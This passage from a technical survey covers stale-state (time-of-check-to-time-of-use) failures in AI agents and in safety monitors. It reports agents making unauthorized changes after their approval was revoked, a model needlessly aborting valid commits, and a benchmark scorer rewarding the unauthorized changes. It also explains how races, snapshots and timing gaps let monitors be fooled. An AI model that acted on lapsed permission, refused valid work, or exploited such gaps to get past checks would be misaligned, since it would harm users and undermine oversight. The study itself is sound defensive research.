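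With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is about eight runs falling to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the plans, which were vulnerable for 55 of the 66 tasks (83%). The automatic detector may have been used to count the vulnerable runs. It catches 14% of vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans, and 14% of 83% is about 12%. If the detector was used, the real share of vulnerable runs was far higher, both with and without the defences.

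### Pages that change before the click: DYNWEB

Few researchers have followed up on this. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by their main subject and found only two on TOCTOU: Lilienthal and Hong's, and a March 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues on agents that operate web browsers. Unlike TOCTOU-Bench, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, DYNWEB, uses pages that actually change while the agent is planning.

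Jiang and colleagues define the failure precisely. Let *s*₁ be the state of the page when the agent observes it, *s*₂ the state when its action *a* arrives, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value that *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

The first condition alone is harmless, since an advertisement can refresh in a corner of the page without affecting the agent's task. The second is met when an advertisement loads on top of the link the agent is about to click, as happened on Forbes magazine's home page.

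DYNWEB has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites. The real cases use rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. Jiang and colleagues ran ten popular open-source agents on all 14 cases. Three of the agents specify where to click by naming a page element, and the other seven give screen coordinates.

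| Type of change | Example | Agents that name elements | Agents that give coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (5 cases) | A subscription box appears over the link to an article | All 3 resisted every case | All 7 failed every case |
| Data (7 cases) | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | All 3 failed every case | All 7 failed every case |
| Expiry (2 cases) | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | All 3 failed both cases | All 7 failed both cases |

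Some agents click by giving the browser a reference to a particular element, such as a button. If the button moves, the click follows it, and if the button is gone, the click usually fails without hitting anything else. Other agents click at fixed coordinates, so the click lands on whatever is there at the time. Midscene reads the structure of the page but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case. This suggests that clicking by reference protected the other three agents, rather than the way they read the page.

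Naming an element is a form of early binding, like opening a file before checking it, and it has the same limit. The name still refers to the right "Buy" button after the price has gone up to $700. The formula covers this case only if the price counts as part of what the click refers to. With an expired code, the website rejects it, so nothing unsafe happens, but a slow agent may keep requesting new codes and missing the deadline.

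The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. The built pages were designed to change while the agent was planning, so this figure reflects how agents perform after a relevant change and is little evidence of how common such changes are. Some of the real cases are very hard to pass. On Yahoo Finance, the agent had to report a share price that updates every few seconds, and an agent that thinks for longer than that will usually report an old price.

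### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues first added a warning to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to be careful about page updates. The warning made no measurable difference. The agent still chose its action from an old observation, and the page could still change before the action reached it.

Their second defence was the check before each click, described in the previous section. It uses two notification features built into web browsers. One reports changes to the page's text, its elements and their attributes, such as a link's destination or whether a button is enabled. The other reports changes in the size of visible elements. The program records these changes from when the agent observes the page until just before the agent acts. If it has recorded none, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

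Jiang and colleagues added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The unprotected agent failed in every case. The protected agent never acted on an outdated page, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. However, the protected agent didn't necessarily complete its tasks, because the program stops it when the page changes. The program also stops it for changes that don't affect the action, and the researchers expect needless interruptions on busy sites.

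The check covers only the page, which can be out of date with the shop's records. If another customer buys the last ticket and the page has not refreshed, the program has no change to record, and the click goes through. Only the shop can catch this, by checking that a ticket is still available when it takes the order.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how well an attacker could hit the window of about 0.13 seconds that remained between the check and the click. If the planning time is equally likely to take any value between *a* and *b*, and the remaining window has length *w*, an attacker who changes the page at a chosen moment succeeds with a probability of at most

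*w* / (*b* − *a*).

For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the formula gives a success rate of at most 0.13/5, or 2.6%. The attack worked twice in 1,000 trials when it was timed for a fixed moment and three times in 1,000 when the moment was random. The formula would allow up to 26 successes in 1,000, so real planning times probably did not fit its assumptions.

These figures hold only if the attacker can't tell when the agent has finished planning. A similar assumption failed for Dean and Hu's repeated file checks. Jiang and colleagues accept that their method leaves a gap and suggest that browsers should close it. An agent would submit its click with a condition, such as the target's identity and position, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held. This would guard against changes to the page, but still not to the shop's records.

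### When the permission changes during the task

In these experiments, prices, layouts and deadlines changed. Permission can also lapse while an agent works. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) mainly proposes a way to check permission at the commit point, but it also reports several experiments on how models respond when permission lapses.

The largest of them used 18 tasks in which an agent reads some information, prepares a change and then writes it to a service. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while its approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that it depended on. In some runs the agent received no signal, in some it received a factual notice with the result of the preparation step, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. Each model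 had 36 runs of each kind, two per task. The service did not check permission, so a write went through even if the agent was no longer allowed to make it.

The table shows in how many runs each model completed the task with an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs with a status query after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
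| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, which also catches harmless security work, blocked many of its requests. The first two models are much smaller than the others, and Qwen2.5 is also considerably older.

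The high numbers in the first column are partly a result of the experiment's design. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task necessarily did so without permission. The other 14 runs are a fairer test because an ordinary read would have shown that something was different. Qwen still made an unauthorized change in 11 of them, Gemma in 13, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered. Even the stronger models relied on their earlier reading more than half the time when reading again would have corrected it.

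A notice reduced unauthorized completions for every model. To separate its effect from accidental differences between runs, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice arrived before the agent had written anything. In these pairs, unauthorized completions fell from 29 to 0 for Sonnet, from 17 to 0 for GPT, from 15 to 0 for Fable, from 32 to 8 for Gemma and from 14 to 3 for Qwen. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in the table, the model had sent the write together with the preparation request, so the notice came too late.

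The status tool helped GPT more than Sonnet, which used it less often. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and almost eliminated its unauthorized changes. Sonnet never ignored a notice, but it checked the status in only 12 runs, and its unauthorized changes fell only from 30 to 22. These models acted correctly on what they were told, so their weak point seems to be deciding to check. Even an agent that always checks can lose its permission after it gets the answer and before it writes.

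The samples are small, and each synthetic task was run once per condition. The 95% confidence interval is 53% to 82% for GPT's 25 out of 36, and 0% to 14% for its 1 out of 36. These results are enough to show that a notice matters, but not to rank the three strongest models.

Another experiment in the paper shows that a low count of unauthorized changes doesn't prove a model is careful. The model received the result of a validity check and could only commit or abort. The check flagged 215 cases as invalid, and 54 others were clean. Qwen committed 207 of the flagged cases, GPT committed 4, and Gemma and Sonnet committed none. But GPT also aborted all 54 clean cases, giving a need to revalidate as its reason, although the experiment did not allow revalidation. Sonnet committed only 22 of the clean cases and Gemma 25. Fable's provider answered only 128 of the flagged cases and 33 of the clean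 ones. Fable committed 8 and 26 of these, respectively, the best combined result. The commit option was named "safe_commit", which Santos-Grueiro acknowledges may have influenced the models.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss unauthorized changes. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents: an address change, a return and a cancellation. τ-bench scores these tasks by comparing the final state of a shop's database with the expected one. He added a revocable permission stored outside that database and revoked it immediately before the agent's first change. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma each made the unauthorized change in all three tasks. Qwen, which rarely finished a task even without interference, made it in one. The official scorer gave full credit to all 13 runs with unauthorized changes.

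The agents had no way of knowing about the late revocation, so this result concerns the scorer, not the models' judgement. In a second version, the permission was revoked when the agent first checked its status, and the reply showed the revocation. Every model that received this reply correctly withheld the change, but the scorer counted all of those runs as failures.

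## Is one consistent snapshot enough for a monitor?

Many rules depend on several facts at once. A bank's monitor may have to add up a customer's accounts before it allows a payment, and a storage monitor may have to confirm that another backup exists before it allows a deletion. The entries in the storage monitor's inventory date from different moments, but a database can supply a snapshot in which all entries reflect the same moment, even while other programs keep writing. Reading from such a snapshot prevents some errors, but database researchers have found others that it does not prevent.

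### What each isolation level allows

A database groups reads and writes into transactions. A transaction either commits, and all its changes take effect together, or aborts, and none do. Many transactions run at the same time, with their steps interleaved. The outcome is serializable if it matches the outcome of running the same transactions one at a time in some order. Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, describe how a popular open-source database added this guarantee. They value it because programmers can then consider each transaction by itself, since a transaction that works correctly alone also works correctly alongside any others.

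Serializability can slow a database down, so many products also offer weaker isolation levels, which let simultaneous transactions interfere with each other in certain ways. The 1992 SQL standard described its levels by which of three kinds of interference, called anomalies, they allow. In *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) showed that a database can avoid all three anomalies, as literally defined, and still produce results that no serial order could. They identified more anomalies and compared the levels again.

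| Anomaly | What happens | Read committed | Repeatable read | Snapshot isolation | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty read | A transaction reads a change that has not committed and may never do so | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Lost update | Two transactions read an item, and one then overwrites the other's change | Possible | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
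| Read skew | A transaction reads one item before somebody's change and a related item after it | Possible | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Phantom | Somebody adds an item that matches a search the transaction has already made | Possible | Possible | Sometimes possible | Prevented |
| Write skew | Two transactions check the same condition, change different items and together break it | Possible | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |

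At read committed, a transaction reads only committed data, but its successive reads can date from different moments. Repeatable read, as Berenson and colleagues define it, also locks each item from the time a transaction reads it until the transaction ends. Other transactions can still add new items, so phantoms remain possible. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data that had been committed when it started, and reading needs no locks. If two overlapping transactions change the same item, the database aborts whichever tries to commit second. This rule, known as "first committer wins", prevents lost updates.

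Read skew can mislead a monitor that collects several facts under read committed isolation. Suppose a customer has $50 in each of two accounts and transfers $40 from one to the other. A transaction that reads the paying account before the transfer and the receiving account after it finds $50 and $90, a total of $140, though the customer never had more than $100. Each figure was correct when the transaction read it. Under snapshot isolation, the same transaction would find either $50 and $50 or $10 and $90.

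Berenson and colleagues' definitions closely follow the behaviour of databases that use locks. *Generalized Isolation Level Definitions* (Adya, Liskov and O'Neil, 2000) gives definitions that also fit other designs, such as databases that keep several versions of each item. The names of the levels are still unreliable in practice. According to Ports and Grittner, PostgreSQL users who asked for "serializable" got only snapshot isolation until version 9.1, and Oracle users still did in 2012. In *ACIDRain*, a security study of online shops, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) triggered lost updates at the level MySQL calls repeatable read. Whoever sets up a monitor therefore needs to find out which anomalies their database actually prevents.

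### Two correct checks that break a rule together

Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, give an example of write skew. A customer has two accounts, A and B, with $50 in each. The bank lets either account go below zero as long as the combined balance stays positive. A $70 withdrawal from A and an $80 withdrawal from B run at the same time under snapshot isolation.

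| Step | Withdrawal from A | Withdrawal from B | Committed balances (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 50 and 50 | Reads 50 and 50 | 50, 50 |
| 2 | Calculates −20 + 50 = 30, which the rule allows | Calculates 50 − 30 = 20, which the rule allows | 50, 50 |
| 3 | Writes −20 and commits | | −20, 50 |
| 4 | | Writes −30 and commits | −20, −30 |

The sum is now −50. If the withdrawals had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have failed its check because there was too little money left. Both checks used the same accurate snapshot and applied the rule correctly. First-committer-wins didn't block either transaction because they wrote to different accounts.

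Transactions can also conflict through records that don't exist yet when they check. In an example from Berenson and colleagues, a set of tasks may total at most eight hours. Two transactions each find seven hours of work and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Because they inserted separate new records, the database again finds no item that both have changed.

A monitor can wrongly approve two requests if it evaluates both before either takes effect. Suppose at least one backup must remain, and two agents each ask to delete a different one of the last two. A snapshot taken before both deletions supports allowing each, but together they leave no backup. Agents that share a budget can overspend it in the same way. Checking before each deletion only whether that backup is in use won't prevent this, because the rule also depends on whether the other backup still exists.

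Ports and Grittner describe one repair in which the shared condition gets its own record and every transaction involved must update it. For the backups, the record could be a count of how many remain. Both deletions would then have to change the same number, and the first-committer-wins rule would abort one of them. This works well for a rule the designers thought of in advance, provided every program that deletes backups updates the count.

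### An anomaly caused by reading

A monitor that only audits can't always rely on a consistent snapshot, even though it writes nothing and so can't take part in write skew. *A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation* (Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil, 2004) gives an example. Brooker, an engineer who had worked on Amazon's cloud servers and storage, recalls in *What Fekete's Anomaly Can Teach Us About Isolation* (2025) that he found the anomaly "spooky" when he first read about it.

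A customer's checking and savings accounts both start at 0. One transaction deposits 20 into savings. Another withdraws 10 from checking and adds an overdraft charge of 1 if the withdrawal takes the combined balance below zero. A third transaction, the reader, only reads the two balances.

| Step | Event | Committed balances (checking, savings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The withdrawal starts and reads both balances as 0 | 0, 0 |
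| 2 | The deposit adds 20 to savings and commits | 0, 20 |
| 3 | The reader starts, reads 0 and 20, and commits | 0, 20 |
| 4 | The withdrawal, still using its snapshot from step 1, adds the charge and commits | −11, 20 |

Three transactions can run one after another in six orders. None of the six gives both what the reader found and the final balances.

| Order | Reader finds | Final balances |
|---|---|---|
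| Deposit, reader, withdrawal | 0, 20 | −10, 20 |
| Deposit, withdrawal, reader | −10, 20 | −10, 20 |
| Reader, deposit, withdrawal | 0, 0 | −10, 20 |
| Reader, withdrawal, deposit | 0, 0 | −11, 20 |
| Withdrawal, reader, deposit | −11, 0 | −11, 20 |
| Withdrawal, deposit, reader | −11, 20 | −11, 20 |
| What actually happened | 0, 20 | −11, 20 |

The charge makes sense only if the withdrawal came before the deposit, but the reader's result requires that the deposit had happened and the withdrawal hadn't. Without the reader, the order "withdrawal, deposit" would explain everything. With it, no order does, even though the reader changed nothing.

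The reader's snapshot was accurate, since the committed balances at step 3 were 0 and 20. With 20 in savings and no withdrawal yet, any later withdrawal of 10 should be free of charge, but a monitor that allowed the withdrawal for that reason would be wrong. An auditor who compared the reader's result with the final balances would find a charge that the bank's own rule doesn't justify.

Ports and Grittner describe a version closer to an audit. A shop files each receipt under the current batch number, and closing a batch raises that number by one. A report then adds up the batch that has just closed. Suppose a cashier's transaction reads the batch number as 7 and pauses. Another transaction closes batch 7, the report adds it up, and then the cashier's transaction files its receipt under 7. The report has missed a receipt from a batch that was supposed to be final. A monitor using such reports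 to total spending would undercount, and nothing in the report would show the error.

### How serializable snapshot isolation works

Cahill and colleagues found a way to keep the speed of snapshots while preventing these anomalies. Their method, serializable snapshot isolation, lets transactions read from snapshots as before but tracks certain dependencies between them. Adya and colleagues had defined three kinds of dependency, each of which means that transaction A must come before transaction B in any equivalent serial order:

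- write-read (wr): B read something that A wrote;
- write-write (ww): B replaced a version that A wrote;
- read-write (rw): A read a version that B then replaced, so A didn't see B's change.

If the dependencies form a circle, no serial order exists. In the bank example, the deposit must come before the reader, which read the 20 (wr). The reader must come before the withdrawal, because the reader read 0 in checking (rw). The withdrawal must come before the deposit, because the withdrawal read 0 in savings (rw).

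Looking for circles takes time and memory, so Cahill and colleagues used a shortcut. Earlier research had proved that under snapshot isolation, every circle contains two read-write dependencies in a row,

*T*₁ →rw *T*₂ →rw *T*₃,

where *T*₁ overlaps with *T*₂, and *T*₂ with *T*₃. Ports and Grittner add that *T*₃ must be the first transaction in the circle to commit. In the bank example, *T*₁ is the reader, *T*₂ the withdrawal and *T*₃ the deposit. In write skew the circle has only two members, so *T*₁ and *T*₃ are the same transaction.

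The database therefore needs to track only read-write dependencies. In the original design, it keeps two yes-or-no flags for each transaction, one for incoming dependencies and one for outgoing. When both are set, the database aborts one of the transactions involved. PostgreSQL keeps more detail, which lets it skip the abort in some cases where the transactions committed in a harmless order.

PostgreSQL finds these dependencies in two ways. If the write came before the read, the version labels stored with each item show that the reader received an older version. If the read came first, PostgreSQL compares later writes against a record it kept of the read. These records don't block other transactions, but PostgreSQL has to keep them after the reader has committed, because a conflicting write can still come later, as it does in the bank example.

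PostgreSQL prefers to abort *T*₂, here the withdrawal. When the withdrawal runs again, the deposit has committed, so the withdrawal reads 20 in savings and adds no charge. The final balances are −10 and 20, and the reader's result fits the order "deposit, reader, withdrawal". A monitor that reads at this level can therefore force someone else's transaction to abort and run again.

Some aborts are unnecessary, because two read-write dependencies in a row don't always belong to a circle. Ports and Grittner considered a more exact method that searches for complete circles, but rejected it, partly because it needs more memory. They also worried that it would miss links outside the database. For example, someone might look up the batch number in one transaction and use it to add up the receipts in another. An exact search would treat the two transactions as unrelated, find no circle and let the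 late receipt through. PostgreSQL's cruder test would still detect the danger, because it doesn't need that link. This helps a monitor that gathers facts with separate queries and combines them in its own code.

The method slows the database only slightly. On a benchmark that imitates an auction site, PostgreSQL handled 422 requests a second with it, compared with 435 under plain snapshot isolation and 208 with locks that make readers and writers wait for each other. It aborted 0.03% of transactions. However, it tracks only transactions that run at the serializable level. If the bank ran its withdrawals at a weaker level, running the monitor's reads at the serializable level wouldn't provide the guarantee.

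The alternative is to check every pair of transactions by hand for possible interference. Grittner and Ports considered this infeasible for Wisconsin's court system, where Grittner worked, because it had hundreds of database tables and more than 20 programmers writing new queries. It is even harder when people or AI agents compose queries on the spot, because nobody can analyse those in advance.

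### Waiting for a safe snapshot

An auditing monitor may read a large part of the database. Tracking so many reads uses a lot of resources and makes conflicts more likely. PostgreSQL has a better option for transactions that declare in advance that they will only read. Ports and Grittner proved that such a transaction can be *T*₁ in an anomaly only if *T*₃ committed before *T*₁ took its snapshot. A snapshot is therefore safe if no overlapping writer that commits has read data replaced by changes included in the snapshot.

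The database usually can't determine this when it takes the snapshot, because some writers are still running. A read-only transaction can be declared "deferrable". PostgreSQL then takes a snapshot and makes the transaction wait until those writers have finished. If one of them has made the snapshot unsafe, PostgreSQL takes a new one and waits again. Once it has a safe snapshot, the transaction can read anything without tracking or risk of an abort.

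In the bank example, a deferrable reader would take its snapshot at step 3 and wait for the withdrawal to finish. The snapshot includes the deposit, but the withdrawal was calculated without it, so PostgreSQL would discard the snapshot and take another. The new snapshot would show −11 and 20, which matches the order "withdrawal, deposit, reader".

Ports and Grittner measured the wait for a safe snapshot 1,200 times on a heavily loaded database. The median wait was 1.98 seconds, 90% of the waits were under 6 seconds, and all were under 20 seconds. PostgreSQL sets no upper limit on the wait, and with some patterns of activity a safe snapshot might never become available. A monitor that must respond by a deadline has to be designed to handle that case.

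An operator might want the monitor to read from a replica, a copy that follows the main database, so that audits don't slow the original. In 2012 PostgreSQL didn't allow serializable transactions on replicas, because the main database didn't track reads there and so couldn't detect their part in an anomaly. Ports and Grittner planned to mark safe snapshots in the stream of updates that replicas receive. A reader could then use the latest safe snapshot, which might be old, or wait for the next one.

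### Consistent but out of date

A safe snapshot ages during the wait to confirm that it is safe, and it ages further while the monitor decides. Even the strongest isolation level doesn't prevent this. He and Yu (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Commit* that a database can correctly accept a change that current facts no longer justify.

Suppose a purchasing agent looks up the stock of a part, finds 40 units and decides to order 60 more to reach a target of 100. While the agent is reasoning, a warehouse worker records a delivery of 60. The agent then places its order, which will bring the stock to 160. The database ran the look-up, the delivery and the order as three separate transactions, one after another, so there is no anomaly to detect. The order depended on the look-up only through the agent's reasoning, which the database does not record.

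Putting the look-up and the order into one long transaction wouldn't solve this in PostgreSQL. The result would be the same as if the order had been placed before the delivery arrived, which is a valid serial execution, so PostgreSQL wouldn't need to abort anything. A single long transaction can also force PostgreSQL to keep records on thousands of others.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) shows formally that a snapshot alone doesn't prevent agents from acting on stale data. The software must also ensure that what the agent read still holds when its action commits. In Khan's example, an agent reads a travel date of 14 June, the user changes it to 21 June while the model drafts the booking, and the agent books the 14th.

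Khan compared two ways to prevent this. Checking at the end whether anything had changed, and starting again if so, used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking the data while the model worked multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lighter version of the final check skipped operations that wrote nothing to the agents' shared memory, and on one workload 3% of cases were stale and went undetected. It would be easy to exempt a monitor from the final check for the same reason, since the monitor writes nothing, even though its verdict allows an action to go ahead.

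The guard therefore has to check the facts behind a verdict. In the purchasing example, the transaction that places the order could lock the stock record, confirm that the stock is still 40, and only then write the order. The lock would last milliseconds instead of the seconds or minutes that the model takes to run.

### Security flaws in online shops

Ordinary web applications often check a fact in one transaction and act on it in another, and attackers have exploited this. In March 2014 an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and overdrew accounts before the exchange updated their balances. Flexcoin lost all the bitcoins it stored and shut down.

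Warszawski and Bailis searched for such flaws in 12 popular programs for running online shops. About two million websites used these programs, more than half of all online shops. The researchers could not try every timing of requests, so they built a tool that starts from a record of normal use. A tester fills a cart and checks out while the database logs each read and write. The tool draws a graph of these operations, grouped by transaction and by request, and connects any two that touch the same data if at least one is a write. Certain loops in the graph mean that some timing of the same requests might produce a result that no serial order allows.

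The tool covers every timing of the recorded requests, but it can't find flaws in functions the tester never used. It also raises false alarms because it doesn't account for protections in the shop's own code. It reported a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per program. The median fell to 37 when Warszawski and Bailis limited the search to the data that three rules depend on. They then tried to break each rule on their own test installations.

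| Rule | How simultaneous requests break it | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| The stock count matches the orders | Two orders each subtract from the same old count | 9 of the 10 they could test |
| Nobody uses a voucher beyond its limit | Several checkouts each find the voucher unspent | 8 of the 9 with vouchers |
| Customers pay for everything they order | A customer adds a laptop during checkout and pays only for a pen | 5 of the 11 they could test |

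That makes 22 vulnerabilities, and only one program, Spree, had none. Five of the 22 came from a weak isolation level. Switching MySQL or PostgreSQL to serializable would prevent all five, but one of them would remain on Oracle or SAP HANA, whose strongest level was snapshot isolation. The other 17 would remain at any level, because the programs didn't put the check and the change in the same transaction. Magento, for example, locked the stock record before changing it, but had checked the stock before that transaction began.

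These results show that the flaws were common and that an outsider could exploit them, but not how often anyone did. Warszawski and Bailis attacked no live shops, and in eight of the 22 cases they added a delay of 200 milliseconds between the shop and its database. Accidents did happen in practice, as when one Magento user found after a sale that a product's stock had fallen to −14. Developers had confirmed seven of the flaws by the time the study appeared, but OpenCart's developer closed the reports, and Broadleaf's preferred to let customers use vouchers simultaneously. *RACEDB* (Chen, Kwon and Lee, 2025) still describes races between web requests as a significant security threat.

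Spree protected its vouchers by checking the limit before marking a voucher as used, again afterwards, and once more near the end of the checkout. Simultaneous checkouts could still interfere with each other, but when they did, they failed instead of spending the voucher twice. Repeated checks didn't protect files from Borisov and colleagues' attack, because the attacker could put the permitted file back before each check. A customer can't remove the mark that another checkout leaves on a voucher, so a later check can still find it.

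## What can a monitor know when the state is spread over several systems?

A database can supply a snapshot because a single system keeps track of all its transactions. But some rules depend on facts held by several systems, such as a bank and a payment company, that communicate only by sending messages. No single system can supply a snapshot of all of them.

Suppose system A holds $100 and system B holds nothing. To transfer $50, A subtracts the money from its balance and sends B a message, and B adds the money when the message arrives. A monitor requests each system's balance and adds the two balances together.

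| Monitor reads A | Monitor reads B | Balances found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A sends the money | Before B receives it | 100 and 0 | 100 |
| Before A sends the money | After B receives it | 100 and 50 | 150 |
| After A sends the money | Before B receives it | 50 and 0 | 50 |
| After A sends the money | After B receives it | 50 and 50 | 100 |

Every balance in the table was correct when the monitor read it. The total of $50 is too low because it leaves out the $50 in transit, and a monitor that also counted messages in transit would get the right total. Counting messages can't correct the total of $150, because the monitor read A's balance before the money left and B's balance after it arrived.

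### Consistent cuts

Separate systems usually don't share a clock exact enough for a monitor to request every balance as of the same instant. Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993), in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, order events by cause and effect instead. Event *e* precedes event *e′*, written *e* → *e′*, if both happened in the same system and *e* came first, if *e* is the sending of a message and *e′* its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from *e* to *e′*. Events that no chain connects are concurrent, and nothing inside the systems shows which came first.

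A cut takes one point in each system's history and includes everything up to that point. A cut *C* is consistent if, for all events *e* and *e′*,

*e′* ∈ *C* and *e* → *e′* imply *e* ∈ *C*.

A consistent cut that includes an event also includes everything that led to it. The total of 150 comes from an inconsistent cut, which includes the receipt of the money but not its sending. The total of 50 comes from a consistent cut, because a message can have been sent but not yet received.

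An inconsistent cut can make a monitor report a problem that doesn't exist. In an example from Babaoğlu and Marzullo, three servers send each other requests, and a server that has sent one waits for the reply. A monitor asks each server which requests it still has to answer. Because the servers respond to the monitor at different times, one reports a request that another sent only after giving its own response. Together, the responses show the three servers waiting for each other in a circle, a deadlock that never existed. A monitor that stopped one server to break this "ghost deadlock" would interrupt healthy work. Asking more often makes the responses more recent, but they can still be inconsistent.

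### The Chandy-Lamport snapshot

In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to record a consistent cut while the systems keep working. Their algorithm assumes that no message gets lost and that messages from one system to another arrive in the order in which they left. It adds special messages called markers, which have no effect on the systems' normal work. Any system can start by recording its own state, and all of them follow three rules:

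- A system that records its state immediately sends a marker on each of its outgoing connections, before any other message.
- A system that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so at once. It also records that nothing was in transit on the connection that brought the marker.
- A system that receives a marker after recording its state looks at what has arrived on that connection since then. It records those messages as having been in transit.

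In the transfer example, suppose B starts a snapshot just after A has sent the money.

| Step | Event | Added to the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends $50, which leaves it with $50 | Nothing |
| 2 | B records its state and sends a marker to A | B's balance: 0 |
| 3 | The money reaches B, whose balance rises to $50 | Nothing yet, but B keeps a note of the message |
| 4 | B's marker reaches A, which records its state and sends a marker to B | A's balance: 50. In transit from B to A: nothing |
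| 5 | A's marker reaches B | In transit from A to B: 50 |

The snapshot contains 50 at A, 0 at B and 50 in transit, which gives the correct total of 100. The markers also rule out the total of 150. If A records its balance as 100 and then sends the money, its marker leaves before the money and reaches B first, so B records its balance while it is still 0.

The recorded state may not have existed at any instant. Suppose A starts with $100 and B with $40. A records its balance, sends its marker and then sends $50 to B. Before the marker arrives, B sends $20 to A. The marker then reaches B, which records a balance of $20. The snapshot has $100 at A, $20 at B and $20 in transit to A, and the total of $140 is correct. But A's balance had already fallen to $50 when B's fell to $20, so the two recorded balances never existed together.

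But they could have existed together. The two payments were concurrent, and if B's had left first, the systems would have passed through exactly the recorded state and ended with the same balances. Chandy and Lamport prove that this is true of every snapshot the algorithm takes. An event is early if it happened before its own system recorded its state, and late if it happened afterwards. A late event can't have influenced an early one, because its message would have arrived behind a marker. Moving all the early events ahead of all the late ones therefore doesn't change the outcome. So some possible order of events leads from the actual state when the algorithm starts, *S*₀, through the recorded state, *S*\*, to the actual state when it ends, *S*₁.

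### Stable and unstable properties

A property is stable if it stays true once it becomes true. For example, a finished computation stays finished, and a group of deadlocked programs stays deadlocked if nobody intervenes. A snapshot is enough to check a stable property. If the property is true in *S*\*, it is still true in *S*₁, and if it is false in *S*\*, it was false in *S*₀, although it may have become true since.

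Chandy and Lamport note that deadlock is not strictly stable if somebody can break it, and they suggest adding a number to the property. For example, "phase 3 has ended" remains true after phase 4 begins. A monitor's designers could number approvals in the same way. "The owner has revoked approval 17" remains true even if the owner later grants approval 18, whereas "an approval is in force" can change from true to false and back.

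Many safety rules concern unstable properties, such as whether a volume is unused, whether at least one backup is available or whether money is left in a budget. Babaoğlu and Marzullo see very little value in checking these with a snapshot, because it can miss a property that was true or show one that never was. For example, if a rule forbade A from holding five times as much as B, the snapshot with 100 and 20 would show a violation that never happened.

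### "Possibly" and "definitely"

A monitor can learn more from the systems' reports by considering every order of events that fits them. *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) defines two answers for a property φ. *Possibly* φ means φ was true at some point in at least one of these orders, and *definitely* φ means φ was true at some point in every one of them.

Suppose two companies each store a backup of the same data, and the backups must never be offline at the same time. Each company takes its backup offline once for maintenance and then brings it back. Each backup therefore has three successive states, which makes nine combinations. The table shows how many backups are available in each combination.

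| | Backup 2 before maintenance | Backup 2 offline | Backup 2 back online |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backup 1 before maintenance** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Backup 1 offline** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Backup 1 back online** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

This grid is a lattice of global states. Each possible order of events is a path from the top left to the bottom right, moving down or right one cell at a time. If the companies exchange no messages, there are six paths, and four of them pass through the 0 in the centre. So the backups were possibly, but not definitely, offline at the same time. The paths may not be equally likely, so the probability isn't necessarily four in six.

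Messages between the companies rule out some of the paths. If the second company starts its maintenance only after hearing that backup 1 is back, the only path left runs down the left side and along the bottom, so the rule held. Suppose instead that the second company starts when it hears that backup 1 has gone offline, and the first company waits to hear that backup 2 is offline before bringing backup 1 back. Every remaining path passes through the centre, so the backups were definitely offline together.

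Checking these answers can be very expensive because the monitor may have to examine every cell. With *n* systems and *k* events in each, there can be up to

(*k* + 1)^*n*

global states. For ten systems with 20 events each, that is about 17 trillion. Cooper and Marzullo reduce the number by having systems report only events that could affect the property, and by having them exchange extra messages that rule out some orders. Clocks can help too. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* gives methods that use real-time clocks and cost less than methods based only on cause and effect, under assumptions its analysis considers reasonable.

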